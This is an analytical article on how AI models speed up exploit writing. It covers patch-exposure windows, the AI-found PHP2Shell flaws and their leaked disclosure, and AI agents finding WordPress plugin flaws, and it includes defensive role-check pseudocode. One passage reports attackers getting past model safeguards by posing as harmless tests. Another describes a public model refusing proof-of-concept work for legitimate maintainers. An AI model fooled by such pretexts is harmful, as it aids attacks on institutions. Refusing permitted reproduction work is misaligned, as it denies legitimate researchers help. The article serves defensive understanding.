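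Microsoft had rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of them. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings may need to change. However, a proof of concept that only causes a crash doesn't contradict a prediction about exploitation. The stronger evidence is that Mythos Preview used one flaw rated "unlikely" to gain full control.

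The researchers also conclude that a lone operator can turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. That goes beyond their results, since Mythos Preview failed on more than half of the patches in each test, although an attacker doesn't need an exploit for every patch.

### How fast people were

For comparison, Xiao and colleagues report that a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. They also mention WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch.

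They may have reversed the Mandiant figure. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) covers 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first used 25 of them (42%) after a patch was available, with 12% used in the first week after the patch and another 15% in the rest of the first month. If these last two figures are percentages of all 60 flaws, as the wording suggests, attackers used 16 of those 25 in *less* than a month. Metrick and colleagues describe the window as often only hours or a few days.

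Their data also date the first known attack, which may come long after someone has finished the exploit, so they don't show that exploits used to take a month to write and now take an hour. Skilled attackers could already work quickly. The larger change is that AI models can now do much of a scarce specialist's work for a few thousand dollars, on many patches at once.

### The exposure window

Suppose half of all machines have a security update after 14 days, and the same fraction of the remaining machines updates every day. The share of unpatched machines then halves every 14 days, so after *t* days it is 0.5^(*t*/14).

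An attacker who takes 30 days to write the exploit could reach the 23% of machines that are still unpatched, but one who takes a day could reach 95%.

The 23% figure depends heavily on the assumed curve. If machines updated at a steady pace instead, half by day 14 and all by day 28, none would still be unpatched on day 30. The one-day figure would barely change, at 96%.

In practice, more installations remain unpatched after several weeks than either curve shows. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion update records from customers of Qualys, which sells patching tools. The records cover flaws on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025, 35% of the affected installations were still unpatched 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 25% on the halving curve. About 9% showed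 no sign of being fixed.

The next table applies the halving curve to faster and slower updating. The 43-day figure is Verizon's median time to fully fix a flaw, as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The 87-day figure is the median for known exploited flaws in a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The two medians come from different data and serve only as examples.

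| Half of machines updated after | Still open if the exploit takes 30 days | Still open if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1% | 79% |
| 14 days | 23% | 95% |
| 43 days | 62% | 98% |
| 87 days | 79% | 99% |

Faster exploits take away most of the advantage careful organisations had over slow ones, whose machines were mostly still unpatched after 30 days. If an exploit arrives one day after the patch, an organisation that used to take 14 days to update half its machines would have to do it in about 11 hours to get back to 23% unpatched.

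Anyone slow to update still has reason to worry, because cheaper exploits make more flaws and targets worth attacking. Xiao and colleagues are particularly concerned about industrial control systems and medical devices, which often can't be updated outside fixed maintenance periods.

### From an exploit to real attacks

The 95% is the share of machines that an attacker could exploit, but most of them may never be attacked. The attacker still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits took over only the JavaScript engine, running by itself. In the complete browser, an attacker would usually need another flaw to escape the sandbox. To use the Windows exploits, an attacker must already have an account or a running program on the machine.

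Statistics on real attacks give very different times because they count different flaws:

- Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. Old flaws that attackers use for the first time push this figure up.
- Mandiant's estimate for 2025, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports, is a mean of minus seven days. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It is negative because attacks on zero-days begin before the patch, so it can fall even if nobody gets faster at exploiting patches.
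- The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, showed an average of under 20 hours in April 2026. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) quotes the figure but warns that it may not be very relevant.

By Garrity's count, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as the 196 and 194 he gives for 2024 and 2025. The number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. By the end of June, then, AI exploit-writing had not caused a visible surge in early attacks. But few people had access to Mythos Preview then, and evidence of exploitation often emerges late.

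Individual cases since then look more like the laboratory results. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*, the security company GreyNoise traced an AI-assisted campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. The attacker started work four days after an August advisory and broke into the first real victim in under four hours. GreyNoise identified 395 affected organisations, but the attacker gained control of the whole internal network at only 12 of them.

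In November, Google described an exposed attack server where AI agents were set up to compare code before and after patches, write exploits and use them without human approval. Investigators found stolen data on the server, though Google didn't show that every exploit worked or that the agents had carried out each intrusion alone. Attackers are evidently trying to automate the process that Xiao and colleagues tested. In October, the first reported attempts to exploit a PHP flaw came 19 minutes after its disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026).

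### Deadlines, stopgaps and releases

Most organisations can't safely install every update within a day, so they have to choose which ones can't wait. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to prioritise flaws by four criteria: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check for signs of a break-in. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into this group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

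Sorting flaws this way frees staff to work on the urgent ones. But evidence that attackers are using a flaw comes too late to protect the first victims, and this matters more when an exploit takes only hours to write. If a system is exposed and exploitation of the flaw is easy to automate, it is safer to assume that an exploit exists from the day the patch is released.

Ordinary computers, phones and browsers should update automatically. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Automatic updates occasionally break something, but for most machines, waiting weeks to update is now riskier.

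Servers often need testing and backups before a patch is installed. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a security practitioner describes how his team used Claude Code to turn a patch for Drupal, a website system, into a working exploit in 51 minutes, with one human intervention. He recommends blocking access to the vulnerable function, or switching it off, until the permanent fix is ready. Such stopgaps can work. In the PaperCut campaign, a filter in front of the server stopped at least one attempt. Somebody needs the authority to apply them without waiting for the next maintenance meeting.

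Only software makers can shorten the wait between publishing a fix and releasing the finished update. Mozilla has moved its small Firefox releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which should cut the 19-day wait considerably. A week is still long compared with an hour, so for serious flaws an open-source project should publish the fix and the finished update as close together as it can.

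## The PHP flaws of October 2026: the same skill used for defence

PHP is the programming language behind WordPress, Drupal and, by one common estimate, 70% of all websites. In August 2026, researchers at two security companies, Calif and Wiz, used AI models to find and exploit two flaws in PHP itself. Either flaw can let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. The researchers reported them privately, and the maintainers released a fix on 21 October, a day earlier than planned because word had leaked. Attackers tried to use the flaws on a huge scale, but about three weeks later ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

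### Errors after a failed request

A web server usually keeps several PHP processes running, called workers, and each worker handles one request after another. If a request needs too much memory, PHP stops it and cleans up. *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, describes two ways this can go wrong. In the first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, memory runs out when PHP has set up only part of the request's data, and the clean-up code treats the unfinished data as complete. In the second, CVE-2026-109619, PHP frees a piece of memory but keeps a reference to it, and a later request on the same worker uses that reference. Both errors corrupt memory, and a skilled attacker can use that to run their own code.

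Updating WordPress or its plugins doesn't fix the two flaws, because they are in PHP itself. According to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), Calif took control of recent versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, and nearly every PHP version since 5.4, released in 2012, has at least one of the flaws. PHP's maintainers rated both at 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

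The danger depends on how a server runs PHP. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists confirmed code execution through both flaws when PHP runs inside the Apache web server. For PHP-FPM, a common set-up that runs PHP as a separate service, it lists a working exploit for the second flaw only. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a Japanese account based on the maintainers' announcement, also reports code execution through the first flaw under PHP-FPM. For two less common set-ups, the only evidence is that researchers read the source code and concluded that an attack should be possible.

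### From a suspicion to an exploit

The maintainers had seen signs of the first flaw two years earlier. According to @IT, a developer fixing the findings of a 2024 security audit noticed signs of trouble when memory ran out. Nobody could show an attack, and every proposed repair would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or forced PHP extension developers to change their code. The maintainers couldn't agree on a repair and gave priority to flaws with a clear effect. Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) quotes the PHP Foundation, which oversees the language's development, as calling the delay "a structural failure".

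On 30 July 2026, OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, a programme that gives reviewers of open-source software access to its models. According to Calif's timeline, which OKDIARIO summarises, its researcher Ryan Austin found several routes of attack on 1 August while working with GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent an exploit on 14 August, and the maintainers confirmed on 15 August that it worked. OpenAI had independently reported the same underlying cause on 11 August.

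Wiz found the problem by accident. Its researcher Sagi Tzadik had asked an AI agent to check whether a weakness in WordPress could also be used against Drupal. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which summarises an article in TIME, writes that the agent reported failure after eight hours but mentioned a problem in PHP it had found along the way. Tzadik at first assumed the model was wrong. His team then spent several days working out the mechanism and reproducing it. UA.News places the discovery in early August, but Wiz's own timeline dates it to 19 August and the report to the maintainers to 24 August.

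The two companies describe the AI's share of the work differently. Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* quotes Wiz's claim that one researcher with the right models and tools "completed in a week" what would have taken an elite team months. Austin is more cautious. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports him saying that he used no special models or tools, and that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted by ITPro, adds that a person decided where to look, starting from a similar PHP bug found in 2004. Calif also had recent practice with PHP. Its list of write-ups, *$ cat bugs.txt* (2026), includes one from May on exploiting a 21-year-old PHP flaw.

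Nobody gave the same task to good researchers without AI for comparison. Wiz belongs to Google, whose Gemini 4 Argon model it used and praised, and OpenAI paid for Calif's audit. The strongest evidence that the models mattered is the timing, since the problem went unexploited for two years and then three groups found it within weeks. But it isn't clear that anyone had tried hard to exploit it in 2024, and the three groups weren't fully independent, because Calif worked in OpenAI's programme and Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Google's model.

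### The leak

About 15 people, including researchers from Wiz and Calif, spent several weeks looking for the common cause and preparing a fix. The maintainers planned to release it at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. The next table combines Fastly's timeline, most of which comes from the PHP Foundation's review, with reports from Amazon and the network company Cloudflare.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
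| 17 October | Someone tries an exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers appear on forums, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The maintainers announce the coming fix and move it to 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first tool named after the flaws |
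| 21 October, about 05:00 | Cloudflare switches on firewall rules against known attacks |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The maintainers release the fixed versions |

The CVE numbers circulated for about 23 hours before the actual release. Some press accounts say that the details leaked two days early, which is correct only relative to the original release date.

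One of the people who posted them was a self-employed consultant. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic by accidentally breaking the PHP* reports that he apologised on the forum Hacker News and said a contact had told him there was no embargo (an agreement to keep quiet until a set time). Chainguard, which sells ready-built software packages, knew about the embargo. It had received the fix in advance so that its packages would be ready, then published them more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying he had made the decision himself after speaking to other researchers. He also pointed out that he had published the fix for everyone, not just customers. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) calls the early release an accident, which doesn't fit Lorenc's account.

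According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), the PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now analyse the compiled fix while most users still had no update. The objection is sound in principle, since Xiao and colleagues had shown how quickly a model can work backwards from a compiled patch. But Chainguard can't have started the scanning, because Fastly had already seen the first tool and the first exploit kit by then.

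None of these mistakes can explain the attempt of 17 October either. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it's unclear how the attacker knew. There may have been an earlier leak, or the attacker may have found the flaw independently, which is plausible because Calif, OpenAI and Wiz had all done so in August.

### Millions of attempts, few break-ins

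Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The total soon passed a million.

Fastly's data are a reason for caution with totals like these. By midday on 22 October, it had stored about 250,000 requests from tools with the flaws' nickname in their names, and about a third of that traffic was labelled by its senders as defensive, such as an organisation checking its own servers. Fastly also tested two patterns that security teams were sharing as signs of a PHP attack. In the hour it measured, 98.6% of the matches for one pattern and 99.9% for the other came from attacks on a different flaw, in software unrelated to PHP. Cloudflare may have counted more carefully, but a large number of attempts is hard to interpret unless the company explains how it recognised them.

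Organisations seemed to disagree about whether attackers were exploiting the flaws. On the day of the release, CISA said it had observed no exploitation, while Amazon called the flaws "broadly exploited". Three days later, the PHP Foundation still knew of no successful case, according to The Vanguard USA. Head Topics' *AI Accelerates PHP2Shell Exploit Discovery and Defense* (2026) reports that CISA confirmed active exploitation on 26 October, though no other account repeats this. Much of the disagreement would be resolved if Amazon meant attempted attacks and the foundation meant successful ones.

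Fastly warns that a company filtering traffic can see attempted attacks but not whether they succeed, so more break-ins may come to light. Most of the break-ins confirmed by mid-November involved Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that reliable code execution requires getting past ASLR, which is hard to do remotely, and that most of the public exploits didn't work reliably on real systems. He thought many had been written with AI by people who hadn't checked the code, and he expects better exploits to follow.

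### A working exploit as evidence

The argument that exploit-writing models favour defenders has five premises:

- A working exploit shows maintainers that a flaw matters.
- It separates real reports from false ones.
- It lets maintainers test a fix and any temporary protection.
- Defenders can know about a flaw first, and can repair it for everybody.
- The repair reaches users before attackers act.

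The PHP case supports the claim about proof well. For two years, the maintainers suspected a flaw, but none of the possible repairs was attractive. After Calif reported code execution on 11 August, they made the repair their top priority, and the exploit that followed proved the report right. But the flaw was in the code throughout those two years, and maintainers who wait for an exploit leave their users exposed. Now that models have made exploits easier to write, the absence of a known attack is a weaker reason to postpone a repair than it was in 2024.

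Proving that a flaw can be exploited doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed either. Calif's list includes three exploits from August that attack the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system over a network, without a login. Calif says FreeBSD decided to document the problem rather than fix it.

False reports are a burden for PHP's maintainers. @IT reports that they had published 15 vulnerabilities since July and had dealt with more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI causes part of this burden. In its May announcement of a security team for the wider PHP ecosystem, the PHP Foundation (2026) wrote that large projects had received credible findings from the new tools, but that many projects were also receiving a flood of reports that looked like careless AI output.

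A program that reproduces a flaw helps because a maintainer can run it instead of arguing about the report. In The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), a member of the new team describes concentrating on such programs and letting each project's experts decide whether the result was a security flaw, an ordinary bug or a mistake. This saves maintainers time only if the person reporting the flaw writes the program first. It also doesn't identify duplicates. Calif, Wiz and OpenAI all sent valid reports about PHP, and somebody still had to work out which reports had the same cause.

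Testing a fix is the most straightforward benefit. If the exploit works before the repair and fails after it, the maintainers have closed that route. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Wiz used AI to develop the exploits and test the patches. But testing one exploit can't rule out other routes. OpenAI reported another route on 18 September, more than five weeks after the first report. Two days after the release, the maintainers published an advisory for a related flaw, CVE-2026-115560, which was still present in the fully patched versions.

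The temporary protections had similar gaps. Cloudflare's firewall rules blocked requests that resembled known attacks, and DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı* reports that attackers tried to change their requests to get around them. Cloudflare described the rules as a stopgap, but they were still useful for websites that couldn't update that day because they stopped most of the crude attempts.

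### The defenders' head start

PHP's defenders had a head start because they knew about the flaw first. PHP is open-source, so attackers could read the code too. Calif's report reached the maintainers ten weeks before the release, and the first known attempt to use the flaw came in the last of those weeks. Without the August findings, the attacker of 17 October might have had a zero-day that nobody was working to fix.

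Wiz credits Gemini 4 Argon with an important part in finding the flaw in August, but Google didn't announce that model until the end of September. If Wiz used it for the original discovery, it had access several weeks before other companies knew about the model.

A head start gets harder to keep secret as more companies share it. Mint lists ten companies, besides Wiz and the maintainers, that helped prepare detection and protection. Including them made sense because firewall rules can protect many websites before their owners have done anything. But Akamai, which was in the group, published *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, which blames companies that treated their privileged knowledge as a chance for publicity, to the detriment of everyone outside the group. The rules for sharing such information aren't legally binding, so the group depended on every member's restraint.

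PHP's maintainers could fix the code for everyone, but they couldn't install the fix on users' servers.

### Too few maintainers, too many old versions

Calif had a working exploit about two weeks after its audit began. The maintainers needed another 68 days to release the fix. Unlike someone writing an exploit, they had to avoid changing how existing programs behave, slowing PHP down, or breaking third-party extensions.

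The PHP Foundation also has a very small staff. Elizabeth Barron, its executive director, told Reuters that she was its only full-time employee, alongside 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware. For this repair, the foundation paid several people to work full-time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, but it can't do that for every report. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells volunteers that a proper response to one security report usually takes more than one sitting, and that they shouldn't feel obliged to give up their weekends. That is sensible advice for unpaid people, but models can produce reports much faster than volunteers working at that pace can handle them.

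The official fixed releases covered only PHP 8.2 and newer. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* puts 27% of PHP websites on version 7 and 7.7% on version 5, which leaves more than a third without an official fix. Other counts are higher. ETN's *Yksi verkkopyyntö voi riittää palvelimen kaappaamiseen* cites a survey in which the security company Mallory found about 884,000 servers reporting version 8.1 or older, or 59% of those with a recognisable version. Tom's Hardware reports that nearly 73% of installations are past the end of their support.

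These figures needn't contradict one another, because Protos counts websites and Mallory counts servers, and one server can host thousands of websites. Mallory's count also includes versions 8.0 and 8.1, which Protos' two percentages leave out. Neither figure is the share of vulnerable machines, because some suppliers had added the fix to old versions without changing the version number. The maintainers published the corrected source code for versions 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, for people able to build PHP themselves, but nothing for versions 5.4 to 7.3.

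Owners often couldn't tell whether they were safe. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that scans from outside produced both false positives and false negatives. Customers of shared hosting had to wait for their provider. The manager of one popular volunteer-run package repository had no update ready on the first day, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

Many organisations therefore switched their websites off, as the British and American authorities had advised for any system that couldn't be updated immediately. Britain took 32 government services offline, and parts of Wikipedia and several Dutch government services also went down. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its guidance on the flaws. Going offline worked as a defence, but the public lost the services for hours or days, much as they would have in a successful attack.

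The premise that repairs arrive in time is the weakest of the five. Attackers were scanning before the maintainers released the repair, and a large share of websites had no official update to install. Filters, shutdowns and quick updates helped keep the number of break-ins low in the first weeks, but so did ASLR and the difficulty of the exploit, and the next flaw of this kind may be easier to exploit.

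Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew a similar conclusion. Mother Jones reports that he called the process of creating the PHP fixes too slow and manual for the number of flaws he expects in the coming months. He suggested that governments might monitor infrastructure across the internet and perhaps even repair other people's servers. This would reach machines that their owners have forgotten. But an uninvited repair can break a service people depend on, and governments would need standing access to a very large number of private systems.

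### Who gets the strongest models

The developers try to give defenders a lead mainly through restricted-access programmes. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs Daybreak and Patch the Planet.

The PHP findings are the most prominent published result of Patch the Planet. OpenAI called the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said it had already found several other significant flaws, which it was working to fix. Until those fixes are public, outsiders cannot judge how serious those other flaws are.

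One objection is that such programmes help organisations that already have good security. Mother Jones gives large companies and government agencies as examples of the trusted partners, and a local utility or hospital as the likely victims when attackers catch up. The developers can answer that repairing a flaw in shared software helps the hospital too. One correction to PHP, for example, covers every website that installs it. They can also point out that open-source projects have access. @IT reports that the PHP work used both Claude Mythos and Daybreak Red to check reports and reproduce exploits, while people made the decisions. But the hospital still has to install the update, and a vetted account with an AI developer doesn't help it do that.

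Honest researchers without vetted access have another objection. The filters that stopped GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym detect requests to write exploits, and a request from a maintainer who wants to prove a flaw can look the same as one from an attacker. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refused even to write a proof of concept. The model may therefore refuse to help a volunteer make the working reproduction that should accompany every report. OpenAI's response is the tiered access in Daybreak, which depends on the user as well as the request. That works for people who can show who they are and what they're authorised to test, which is easier for an established company than for an independent researcher.

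Austin said he used nothing out of the ordinary, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been released in July. If the public version was enough, attackers could have used it too, and the programme's main contribution was to pay an expert to look at PHP. However, his account may have been exempt from some filters, which would have let him use the same model for work that it refused to do for other users.

### Open-weight models and the length of the lead

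Filters and vetting lose much of their effect once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Mother Jones puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, without giving a source. The AISI estimate that Haigh cited is 4 to 6 months.

A lead of either four or 12 months over open-weight models would have been long enough to fix the PHP flaws. An open-weight model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol four months after its July release would appear in November 2026, a few weeks after the fix, and one that took 12 months would appear in July 2027. But servers with PHP 5 or early versions of PHP 7 will probably still be running on either date, and by then attackers will have the public patch to work from. The lead gives maintainers time to find and fix flaws in current software, but it does much less to protect software that its owners never update.

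OpenAI expects findings like those in PHP to increase sharply in the coming months. If OpenAI is right, delaying defenders' access to strong models would leave more flaws for attackers to find later with open-weight models. This is a good reason to give defenders access early, but it assumes that maintainers can keep up with the reports, and the PHP Foundation was already struggling to do so.

### How attackers have used the models

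Attackers are already using AI models, without waiting for open-weight ones to catch up. According to Mother Jones, The Information reported on the day of the PHP release that hackers had largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America. They used models from Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot, and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). The hackers reportedly got past some of the safeguards by convincing the models that they were taking part in a test in a harmless environment.

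The figure of 400 is the number of institutions attacked, and Mother Jones doesn't say how many of the attacks succeeded, how much money the hackers took, or which steps the models carried out. The report is good evidence that criminals can use commercial models at scale, but not that the models found new flaws or wrote difficult exploits.

The trick works because authorised testing is a normal use of these models, and a false description of a test can look exactly like a true one. Checking the customer's identity and right to test a particular target is a better safeguard than judging the description in the prompt. This check can't help with an open-weight model, which the attacker runs without an account.

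It is less clear how much AI contributed to the attacks on PHP. One scanning tool went from version 4.0 to version 7.2 in about eleven hours, a pace that suggests automated coding. But Fastly couldn't establish whether AI had written any of the tools. It found that the traffic was ordinary, with fixed requests sent to long lists of addresses from the kind of rented servers used for most scanning. Unskilled attackers could get a program that looked like an exploit within hours, but Perkal's remark about unreliable AI-written exploits suggests that many couldn't tell it didn't work.

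## WordPress plugins: cheap flaw-finding and missing role checks

In May 2026, researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security presented a system of AI agents that had found more than 300 critical zero-days in WordPress plugins in 72 hours, at a cost of about $20 per flaw. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, the researchers built the system in three days. Plugin flaws are often much simpler than the memory flaws in V8 or PHP. In early 2026, the most common type was a missing role check, which a developer can usually fix with a line or two of code.

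### How the agents found 300 flaws

An AI agent reads a plugin's source code and marks places that look exploitable. The system then uses Docker, a program that runs software in isolated packages, to start a fresh test site with the plugin installed. An agent tries the suspected attack on that site by controlling a Chrome browser through an MCP server. The agent confirms the flaw if an account without special rights can change a protected setting.

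The live test removed more than 80% of the false positives before any person saw them. The accuracy of the remaining findings also depends on how many false positives there were at the start, which Help Net Security doesn't report. If the code analysis produced 300 real flaws and 1,000 false positives, for example, removing 80% of the false positives would leave 200, and 40% of the remaining findings would be wrong. If it produced only 100 false positives, about 6% of the remaining findings would be wrong.

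The test probably also discarded some real flaws. Steven Yu, a threat researcher at TrendAI, said the agents get stuck when an attack needs a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. Sometimes a person also has to decide whether a feature is dangerous or works as intended.

Yu calculated the $20 per flaw from the roughly 222 million tokens the agents used, so the whole campaign cost about $6,000. These figures apparently leave out the researchers' work. Checking each finding by hand before reporting it took them 30 to 60 minutes, or 150 to 300 hours for 300 flaws. At $50 an hour, that would add $25 to $50 per flaw, more than the AI cost. Attackers can skip part of this work because they don't have to write a report and lose little if an attack fails.

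Yu warned against expecting to find a flaw in any given WordPress site for $20. The price depends on how secure the code is, and he said other software might not give the same results at this cost. The $20 is also an average over many plugins. Someone targeting one site can attack only that site's plugins, which may not contain such a flaw. For comparison, Mythos Preview's exploits for known V8 flaws cost about $1,400 each. Still, Yu thinks any motivated attacker with a credit card could already run a similar campaign.

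The flaws included missing checks on users' permissions, unsafe database queries and several ways for a stranger to run code. One agent found a way to replace a plugin with an older version, recognised that the older version had its own flaws, and combined the two into a working attack. Yu said nobody had prompted or taught it to do this.

Help Net Security calls all 300 flaws critical but doesn't say how many sites use the affected plugins. One plugin had more than 1,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which suggests a fair number of users. A critical flaw in a plugin that runs on 50 sites is much less dangerous than the same flaw in a popular one, so the number of flaws alone is a poor measure of how many sites were at risk.

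### Why plugins are easy targets

WordPress.org, the project's official site, offers about 78,000 plugins and themes (a theme controls a site's appearance), according to WordPress' *Protect The Shire* (2026). Help Net Security's figure of more than a million plugins can be right only if it includes many from other sources. Sixty-nine WordPress.org plugins run on more than a million sites each, and many of those have a single developer. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these plugins can use it against every site that hasn't updated it.

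The quality of plugin code varies a lot. WordPress' *A Year in the Plugins Team* (2026) reports that reviewers checked 12,713 new plugins in 2025 and found 59,137 problems, nearly five per plugin. For 38.7% of the plugins, the developer never replied. AI coding tools have since brought in many more developers, including beginners. In May 2026, WordPress received about 700 new plugins a week, 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, according to its *Update on the status of the team* (2026). The team argues that quality hasn't suffered, because the approval requirements haven't changed and the average number of problems per plugin has fallen. But approval covers only the first version, and a developer can add a flaw in any later update.

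Paid plugins aren't necessarily safer. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) found three times as many flaws under attack in paid plugins and themes as in free ones. Patchstack, which sells protection for WordPress sites, says independent researchers can't easily get the code of paid products. It had made a special effort to examine them that year, which may explain part of the difference.

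Patchstack counted 11,334 new flaws in the WordPress ecosystem in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. Plugins accounted for 91% and themes for 9%. WordPress core, which every site runs, had only six, all low priority. Most of the 11,334 flaws were not very dangerous. Patchstack wrote protection rules for 36% and expected mass attacks on 17%.

Many flaws also remain unpatched after they become public. Patchstack published 46% of flaws before the developer had released a fix. The *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Wordfence, which makes a security plugin, lists 747 flaws that were unpatched at the end of March. That is 27% of the 2,738 flaws Wordfence recorded that quarter, if all 747 were among them. Wordfence counted at the end of the quarter instead of on the day of publication, so some developers had had more time to release a fix.

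Missing authorization was the largest category in Wordfence's list, with 753 flaws, or 27.5%. Judging by their titles, seven of the ten flaws for which Wordfence blocked the most attacks also involve missing or faulty authorization, and those seven account for about 33 million of the top ten's 50 million blocked requests. Patchstack likewise found that broken access control, a broader category, was the most exploited type in 2025. Both companies count attempts, so their figures don't show how many sites attackers took over.

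### A role check, step by step

Suppose a clinic's website has a booking plugin with a separate calendar for each doctor. One setting is the email address that receives a copy of every booking. The clinic wants administrators to manage every calendar, editors to manage only their own, and subscribers to manage none. Subscriber is WordPress's lowest standard role, and many sites give it to anyone who signs up, according to Bluehost's *WordPress Core Security Initiative Narrows Bug Bounty*.

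In simplified form, the plugin saves the settings like this:

```
save_calendar_settings(request):
    calendar = find_calendar(request.calendar_id)
    calendar.copy_to = request.copy_to
    save(calendar)
```

WordPress runs this function for any logged-in user who sends the right request. Showing the settings page only in administrators' menus doesn't block that request from other users, though the developer may think it does. A subscriber who sends it can have a copy of every patient's booking sent to his own address.

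Before changing anything, the function needs to answer four questions:

- Who is calling? WordPress works this out from the login cookie.
- Did the caller mean to send this request? An anti-forgery token helps to establish this.
- Does the caller's role permit changing calendar settings? This is the role check.
- Does it permit changing this particular calendar? This is the object check.

The repaired version asks all four:

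```
save_calendar_settings(request):
    user = logged_in_user()
    if user is nobody:                            refuse
    if not valid_token(request.token, user):      refuse
    if not may(user, "manage calendars"):         refuse
    calendar = find_calendar(request.calendar_id)
    if not may(user, "manage", calendar):         refuse
    calendar.copy_to = request.copy_to
    save(calendar)
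```

The next table shows which calendars a logged-in user can change, depending on the checks in the code. The clinic wants the result in the last column.

| Role | No role or object check | Role check only | Role and object checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | All | None | None |
| Editor | All | All | Own calendar |
| Administrator | All | All | All |

If the plugin checks only the user's role, an editor can still change another doctor's calendar by putting that calendar's number in the request. Wordfence counts this mistake separately, as "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", and recorded 77 cases in the first quarter.

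Flaws that a subscriber can exploit are the most urgent. Patchstack's research lead writes in *The Future of The Patchstack Bug Bounty Program* (Jong, 2026) that essentially all the serious WordPress flaws his company has seen attackers use required no login, or at most a subscriber or customer account.

### Why the anti-forgery token is not enough

The token protects against a different attack. Suppose one of the clinic's administrators is logged in and opens a hostile web page in another tab. That page can make the browser send the settings request to the clinic's site, and the browser may attach the administrator's login cookie automatically. If it does, the request passes the role check because the administrator's role permits the change.

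To prevent this, WordPress puts a secret value, which it calls a nonce, into its own settings form. The hostile page can't read the value, and the function rejects any request without it.

The token shows that the request probably came from a page WordPress made for this user, but not what the user is allowed to do. WordPress gives a valid token to anyone who can open a page containing it, so if the booking plugin also puts the token on a page for subscribers, every subscriber can get a valid one.

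A token can still block an attack by accident. Jong describes a report that claimed a severe flaw but depended on a token that the plugin never showed to ordinary visitors. Its author wrongly assumed that an attacker could generate one. Patchstack fairly counts such reports as invalid, but the developer should still add the role check, because the protection ends if somebody adds the token to a page that ordinary visitors can see.

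### Flaws that pass every role check

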